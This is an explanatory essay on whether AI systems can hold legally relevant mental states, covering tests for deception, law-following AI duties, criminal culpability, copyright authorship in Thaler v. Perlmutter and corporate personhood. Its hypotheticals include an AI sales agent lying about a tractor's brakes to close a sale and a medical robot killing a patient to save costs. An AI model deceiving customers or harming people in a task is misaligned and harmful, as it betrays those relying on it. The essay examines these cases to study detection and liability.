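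In the tractor case, an investigator could rerun the conversation, which isn't possible with a human clerk, and change only one thing by telling the AI agent that the sale is already final. The investigator would then ask about the brakes again. If the agent now gives their true age, its earlier answer was probably a means of making the sale. If it repeats the false answer, it may just have been wrong.

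The test doesn't require a view about what the machine feels. But Ward and colleagues' definition assumes that the system acts on a causal model of its surroundings in a robustly optimal way, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far this is true of language models. An investigator would also have to repeat the conversation many times, because a model's answer can change for reasons unrelated to the sale.

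Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure, the Functional Intentionality Test. Evaluators set a system planning problems and tasks that require tools, disrupt its work, and score it from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

- purpose (P), whether it keeps to a stable objective
- foresight (F), whether it anticipates consequences
- volition (V), whether it starts things without a prompt
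- temporal commitment (T), whether it persists over time and through interruptions
- coherence (C), whether its steps fit its goals and its explanations

The overall score is the average:

$$\text{FIT} = \frac{P + F + V + T + C}{5}$$

A score below 1 puts a system at level 0, and a score of 3.6 or more puts it at level 4. Higher levels call for closer supervision. Chiappetta and Mahari have not yet tried the measure on real systems. They score their one example, an imaginary assistant that drafts commercial contracts, at about 3.0, or level 3, and suggest that a lawyer should approve its key clauses.

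This measure would be of limited use in the tractor dispute, because it rates what a system can do in general, while fraud depends on what the AI agent knew when it answered one question. Averaging the scores can also hide weaknesses that matter for the measure's own purpose, deciding how much supervision a system needs. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which puts it at the same level as the contract assistant even though it can't anticipate harm at all.

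Chiappetta and Mahari recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards. But one of their suggestions is to limit a system's planning to reduce its foresight, which would also make it unable to avoid the harms it no longer foresees.

### Judging the act without the mental state

If none of these methods works, O'Keefe and colleagues think the law can often be applied to AI agents without the mental state. Their example is deceptive business practices, a minor crime in the Model Penal Code that includes making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. A human commits it only if they know the statement is false or are reckless about whether it is. An AI agent that never makes such statements to obtain someone's property complies with the law, whether or not it can know anything.

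If it does make one, a court could find a violation when a reasonable person with the same information and cognitive capabilities would have expected the harm. O'Keefe and colleagues would call this a "deceptive business practice*", with an asterisk to distinguish it from the human crime. Alternatively, legislators could write a separate criminal code for AI agents.

This is good guidance for developers, who don't need a theory of machine knowledge to train an agent not to make false statements. In court, it doesn't distinguish deception from error, a drawback it shares with Ayres and Balkin's reasonableness standard. It also keeps a mental state it was supposed to remove, because trying to obtain someone's property involves intention.

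Some offences differ from lawful conduct only in their intent. American law defines spoofing, a form of market manipulation, as placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution. Traders lawfully place and cancel orders all the time. If a trading agent had to avoid the act regardless of intent, it could never cancel an order.

It is also debatable whether a reasonable human is the right standard. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a study in which language models shared a bias of human jurors. Both judged a failure to take a precaution more by how common the precaution was than by its cost and effectiveness. That is encouraging if machines should judge as people do, but some legal scholars think machines should meet a higher standard where they can outperform people. One proposal would count an AI system's behaviour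 as unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the average for all humans and machines doing the same activity.

### Who answers for the act

Chatterjee and Fromer examine the machine's functional states to decide whether the company behind it is liable. O'Keefe and colleagues attribute the act to the AI agent and place a separate duty on people to ensure their agents follow the law. This duty could fall on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses an AI agent, and it could be strict or require only reasonable care. They list such options without choosing one. For government work, they would also require tests before deployment and make permission to deploy depend on the results.

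Suppose the tractor dealer carefully chose a well-tested AI agent, and it still lied to a customer. Under the Essay's theory, the dealer is liable, as it would be for a dishonest clerk. If the dealer's only duty was to take reasonable care that the agent was law-following, the dealer may owe the customer nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues say their proposal would complement employer-style liability, and this customer would need both. They also suggest making contracts voidable when a lawless AI agent induces a person to enter them, which would let the customer return the tractor.

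Critics object that calling an AI system an actor hides the people behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues quote Daniel Leufer's complaint that this "masks the human agency behind certain processes", and Balkin's remark that people who criticise algorithms are really "criticizing the Rabbi, not the Golem". O'Keefe and colleagues reply that developers and users of AI agents are creating and directing a new kind of actor, and that describing this accurately makes it easier to say what those people owe. If AI agents had no duties, a company or government could remove the legal duties attached to a job by giving it to an AI agent instead of a human.

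Looking for purpose in a machine can expose the people responsible. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's goal-directedness as evidence of its developer's and deployer's state of mind. If developers design a system's reward function to get around copyright protections, that is direct evidence that they intended to infringe.

But in that example somebody intended the wrong. Chiappetta and Mahari are concerned with harm that no human specified or anticipated, where they expect responsibility to dissipate among developers, deployers and users. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a proposal to lower the standard of care for developers when the AI behaved more reasonably, which would let the machine's conduct partly excuse the people who made it. The reply to the critics therefore works only if legislators enact the duties on people at the same time as those on AI agents.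 Otherwise, defendants could blame a machine that has no money to pay damages.

### Which side of the hypothesis

The Essay ends with the hypothesis that consciousness may matter for rightsholders and responsible agents, but perhaps not where the law only protects other people from the actor. A legal actor has no rights, and its duties exist to protect others, so the hypothesis would group it with copyright infringement, where a mental state's function may be enough without consciousness. But the law would also treat the actor's acts as its own and judge whether it had broken the law, which seems much like treating it as a responsible agent.

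The functional side still fits better, because O'Keefe and colleagues care more about preventing harmful false statements than about whether an AI agent is morally culpable. The penalties they discuss fall on people and organisations. A finding that the tractor dealer's agent broke the law might lead to damages, a cancelled sale or a redesign, and none of these implies that the machine deserves to suffer.

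A proposal by Arbel and colleagues is harder to classify. They want the law to penalize AI agents themselves, for example by confiscating assets, when people can't fully control them. They say the reasoning is purely pragmatic and doesn't depend on consciousness, because a competent agent will avoid conduct that sets back its goals. But an agent can't lose assets unless it controls some, so they would have AIs run human-owned "algorithmic corporations", which would have duties but also rights to hold property, make contracts and go to court in their own names.

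## Punishment, authorship and rights: where consciousness may still matter

The algorithmic corporations that Arbel and colleagues propose could own property and lose it as a penalty, even if the AIs running them felt nothing. Many people would say that such a penalty isn't really punishment, and that a thing without feelings shouldn't have rights. Chatterjee and Fromer set out an argument for each view near the end of the Essay, but they neither defend nor reject these arguments.

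The argument about crime is that the law punishes people because they deserve it, and perhaps nobody deserves punishment for something they never consciously experienced doing. The argument about authorship is that an author owns rights in the work, only a person can own rights, and being a person requires a conscious mind.

People who make the argument about crime often assume that only a conscious being can be a moral agent. Chatterjee and Fromer doubt this, and ask what experience would add to a machine's equivalent of moral deliberation. One answer is that a being who has never felt pain can't fully understand why causing pain is wrong, though this leaves open whether criminal law requires that much understanding.

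### What "conscious" means in criminal law

Under the Model Penal Code, a driver who hits a cyclist acted purposely if hitting the cyclist was the driver's aim, or "conscious object". A driver who only wanted to get past, but was practically certain of hitting the cyclist, acted knowingly. One who noticed a serious and unjustified risk and carried on was reckless, and one who should have noticed it but didn't was negligent.

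"Conscious" here could mean feeling something, or having information available for reasoning, controlling behaviour and telling other people, which the philosopher Ned Block calls access consciousness. Access consciousness is enough to tell the four drivers apart. The reckless driver differs from the negligent one because information about the risk reached whatever process decided to keep driving. We can say the same of a self-driving car without assuming it felt alarmed.

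The Code's definition of a voluntary act is less clear about whether experience matters. It excludes movements during sleep or unconsciousness, but sleepwalkers lack normal judgment and control as well as normal experience, so the exclusion doesn't show which of these matters. The definition also includes effort that is "either conscious or habitual", so a driver who changes gear without noticing has still acted.

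The wording therefore doesn't clearly require feeling. But retributivists, who think punishment should give wrongdoers what they deserve, can accept this and still treat experience as a condition of being punishable, much as sanity is.

### Whether an AI system can be guilty

Lagioia and Sartor argue in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (2019) that some AI systems can have the states of mind that crimes require. Their article came out a few months before the Essay.

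Fromer and Chatterjee treat awareness as information processing. A system is aware of its situation if it takes in data, combines them into a usable picture and predicts what may happen next. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did this when it read the board and worked out its opponent's likely replies. For intention, they rely on Bratman's theory, as O'Keefe and colleagues later did, and on a kind of software modelled on it, which stores beliefs, goals and plans separately. If someone tells such a program to search for 15 minutes and then buy a song at the lowest price it has found, it will end up believing that one seller is cheapest and intending to buy from that seller.

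Chatterjee and Fromer give the example of a medical robot that kills a patient with a drug. In one version, the patient had an allergy that the robot didn't know about. In the other, the robot knew and gave the drug in order to kill the patient, perhaps to avoid an expensive treatment. The first robot needs better information or a narrower job, while the second needs different goals. These different remedies are a good reason to distinguish the two cases, whether or not either robot feels anything.

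The one real case Fromer and Chatterjee discuss is the Random Darknet Shopper, a bot that artists programmed in 2014 to buy one random item a week from a dark web marketplace for an exhibition in Zurich. Its purchases included trainers, a fake Louis Vuitton handbag and ten ecstasy pills. The Swiss authorities seized the bot, but the prosecutor later dropped the charges because the public interest in the questions the exhibition raised justified possessing the drugs. A human who bought the pills would have committed a crime, but a bot that picks at random hardly intended to buy drugs, even on a functional account of intention.

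Criminal responsibility requires both a guilty state of mind and the ability to recognise reasons and respond to them. Lagioia and Sartor compare an AI system that obeys the law only to avoid penalties with a "partial psychopath", who understands the penalties for hurting people but not why hurting them is wrong. The legal scholar Stephen Morse thinks such people should face civil confinement rather than punishment. Lagioia and Sartor agree with current law, which generally holds partial psychopaths responsible, and conclude that an AI system doesn't need moral motivation to be responsible either. They think the decision to punish an AI system should depend on practical matters, such as whether the threat of punishment would deter it.

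But psychopaths, though they may lack guilt and sympathy, consciously experience committing the crime and sitting in prison. The law's treatment of them suggests that an offender can be responsible without moral feelings, but not that an offender can be responsible without any feelings. Lagioia and Sartor also mention reprogramming as a possible sanction for a malicious AI system, but it is hard to see how that differs from repairing it.

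Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, deny that AI systems can be culpable. They say that moral agency in Western law and philosophy requires a conscious self with subjective experience, as well as intent and rational judgment. They state this in a note without arguing for it, so they don't explain what experience adds.

If they are right, there will be some harms for which no one is criminally responsible. Nerantzi and Sartor (2025), in *Crimes without criminals*, use the term "hard AI crime" for harmful acts by AI systems that no human planned or could have foreseen. These acts call for some legal response, but the lack of a guilty human doesn't make the machine deserve punishment, and the response could be compensation or regulation instead.

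### Machines as authors

The leading American decision on machine authorship is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which does not cite the Essay. In 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register the copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the Creativity Machine, a system he had built, as the only author and himself as the owner. The Copyright Office refused because no human had created the picture, and the court upheld the refusal.

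Judge Patricia Millett wrote in the opinion that "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." She used this as one of several clues that "author" in the Copyright Act means a human being, because the Act defines a joint work partly by its authors' intention to merge their contributions. Other clues were the Act's references to authors' deaths, widows, children, nationalities and signatures. Her remark is therefore much narrower than a rejection of everything Chatterjee and Fromer argue.

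The judges added that none of these provisions sets a necessary condition for authorship. An author can be childless, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote books that qualified for copyright even though the law barred them from owning it. So the D.C. Circuit didn't have to decide what an intention is, or whether a machine could have a functional one. The example of married women also weakens the first step of the Essay's argument about authorship, since they could be authors without being able to own the rights.

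The judges left open whether the Constitution itself requires a human author. They also refused to consider Thaler's argument that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, since he had given up that argument at the Copyright Office. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Abbott asked the Supreme Court whether a work can have copyright without a "traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The Solicitor General urged the justices not to take the case, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). The justices turned it down without comment on March 2, 2026, which leaves the decision in place but doesn't endorse its reasoning.

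Nelson (2026), in *SCOTUS Rejects Thaler's Appeal*, says the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case makes clear that authorship "requires a human mind". This conflates the rule that authors must be human with the rule that they must be conscious. Monkeys are presumably conscious, but in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) the Ninth Circuit refused to let a macaque sue over photographs it had taken of itself. In an earlier case, the same court required a worldly author for a book that both sides attributed to celestial beings. A rule requiring only consciousness would allow the macaque, and perhaps the celestial beings, to be authors, whereas a rule requiring a human would exclude even a machine that everyone agreed was conscious.

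The trial judge in Thaler's case had also described an author as "an originator with the capacity for intellectual, creative, or artistic labor", as quoted in AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again*. This definition depends on what the originator can do, so a machine might meet it without feeling anything. But the judge also insisted on human creativity.

Millett came closest to the Essay's reasoning when she discussed incentives. She pointed out that the Creativity Machine doesn't respond to economic ones. She accepted that later machines might, mentioned the android Data from *Star Trek*, and left the problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

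Chatterjee and Fromer's point about incentives and infringement seems to make consciousness irrelevant to authorship too. If a machine wrote more songs when it could sell them, copyright would be working as intended, whether or not the machine was conscious. Consciousness would matter more in a system like France's, which also protects an author's personal bond with the work.

Note 138 of the Essay supports the contrary argument by citing Christopher Buccafusco's theory that an author must intend to produce mental effects in an audience. That theory more clearly requires a conscious audience than a conscious author.

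### Giving the copyright to the human in charge

Mukherjee and Chang avoid the question of the machine's mind by giving the copyright to a human. They consider systems such as OpenAI's Deep Research, which choose their own sources, weigh conflicting information and structure the final report. If someone asks for a report on the cost of limiting climate change, the system might shift the focus to the ethics of adapting to it because of what it finds in recent scholarship. Once the user has worked the result into a report, it may be impossible to say who contributed what. Image generators are an easier case, in their view, because the person writes prompts and selects the results while the system only makes images.

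When nobody can separate the human and AI contributions to a work, even after reasonable efforts to record where they came from, Mukherjee and Chang want courts to treat them as equivalent and give ownership to the human who orchestrated the work. They call this "functional equivalence", a term unrelated to functional mental states, and compare it to the rule that an electronic signature is as good as one on paper. They present it as a practical default that doesn't imply moral parity between people and machines.

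The proposal is compatible with *Thaler* as long as a human directs the work, because the D.C. Circuit accepts copyright in works that people make with the help of AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* predicts that the human-author rule will therefore have little practical effect. The rule may have more effect than that, since the Copyright Office has refused to register AI-generated images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose listed author was human.

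Mukherjee and Chang's rule also has the odd consequence that someone whose contribution is clearly small may get nothing, while someone whose contribution nobody can measure gets everything. Requiring reasonable records makes this harder to exploit, but courts would still have to decide how much orchestration is enough. Typing one sentence and accepting whatever comes back, for example, involves little orchestration.

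### Corporations

Corporations are the obvious counterexample to the hypothesis that consciousness matters for holding rights and being responsible. Courts convict them of crimes and they own many copyrights, yet hardly anyone thinks they feel anything.

The best reply is that corporations get their mental states and rights from human beings. American prosecutors usually convict a company by proving that an employee committed a crime on the job, at least partly for the company's benefit, so a conscious person had the guilty mind. Copyright law works similarly. When employees create a work as part of their job, the employer is "considered the author" under the Copyright Act. The D.C. Circuit relied heavily on the word "considered", reading it to mean that a human creates the work and authorship then passes instantly to the employer. Thaler had argued that the Creativity Machine was his employee,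 and the judges answered that even an employee's work needs a human creator.

Mukherjee and Chang likewise distinguish AI systems from corporations because rational actors govern corporations. This makes corporations a poor precedent for punishing a machine when no human did anything wrong. But anyone who makes this reply concedes that whatever the law punishes, or whatever owns the copyright, needn't be conscious. There need only be a conscious human somewhere in the history of the crime or the work, which is a weaker condition than the one in the hypothesis.

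Sometimes the law doesn't require any human to have the guilty state of mind. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The First Circuit approved an instruction that let the jury add together what different employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. A bank can therefore legally know something that nobody has the experience of knowing.

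This is good evidence that knowledge in criminal law can be functional, but the same may not be true of other mental states. Some courts, for example, have refused to find an intent to deceive by combining the states of mind of several people who each lacked that intent.

### Rights for the holder's own sake

Corporations also show that "legal person" can mean very different things. For Mukherjee and Chang, the law attributes rights on the basis of human agents' consciousness and culpability. Lagioia and Sartor use a much thinner concept from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, in which a legal person is anything that has, or can have, rights or duties. On this view, legislators could make an AI system a person under criminal law just by giving it duties backed by criminal sanctions, without giving it any rights. O'Keefe and colleagues would call such a system a legal actor rather than a person.

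Each view fits part of the law. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish fictional persons, such as corporations, from non-fictional ones, such as human beings. The law creates fictional persons to manage complicated relationships between people, and it can abolish them. Non-fictional persons have rights because of facts about their nature, such as their dignity, and the law merely recognises them. When a country makes a river a legal person, they argue, the person is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself.

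The hypothesis is more plausible if it covers only the rights of non-fictional persons. Legislators who wanted an AI-run company to own copyrights could create a fictional person without knowing whether the AI was conscious. But rights to life and to freedom from slavery protect their holders for their own sake, and it is much harder to see why an AI system that can't experience anything should have them. Someone who bases these rights on dignity, however, might not require experience.

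Alexander and colleagues expect some of the pressure for recognition to come from people who get attached to companion robots and may want to leave them money or marry them. A robot could inherit as a fictional legal person, as a company or a charity does now. Marriage requires consent, which is another mental state requirement, and few people would accept a spouse whose consent was functional but not conscious.
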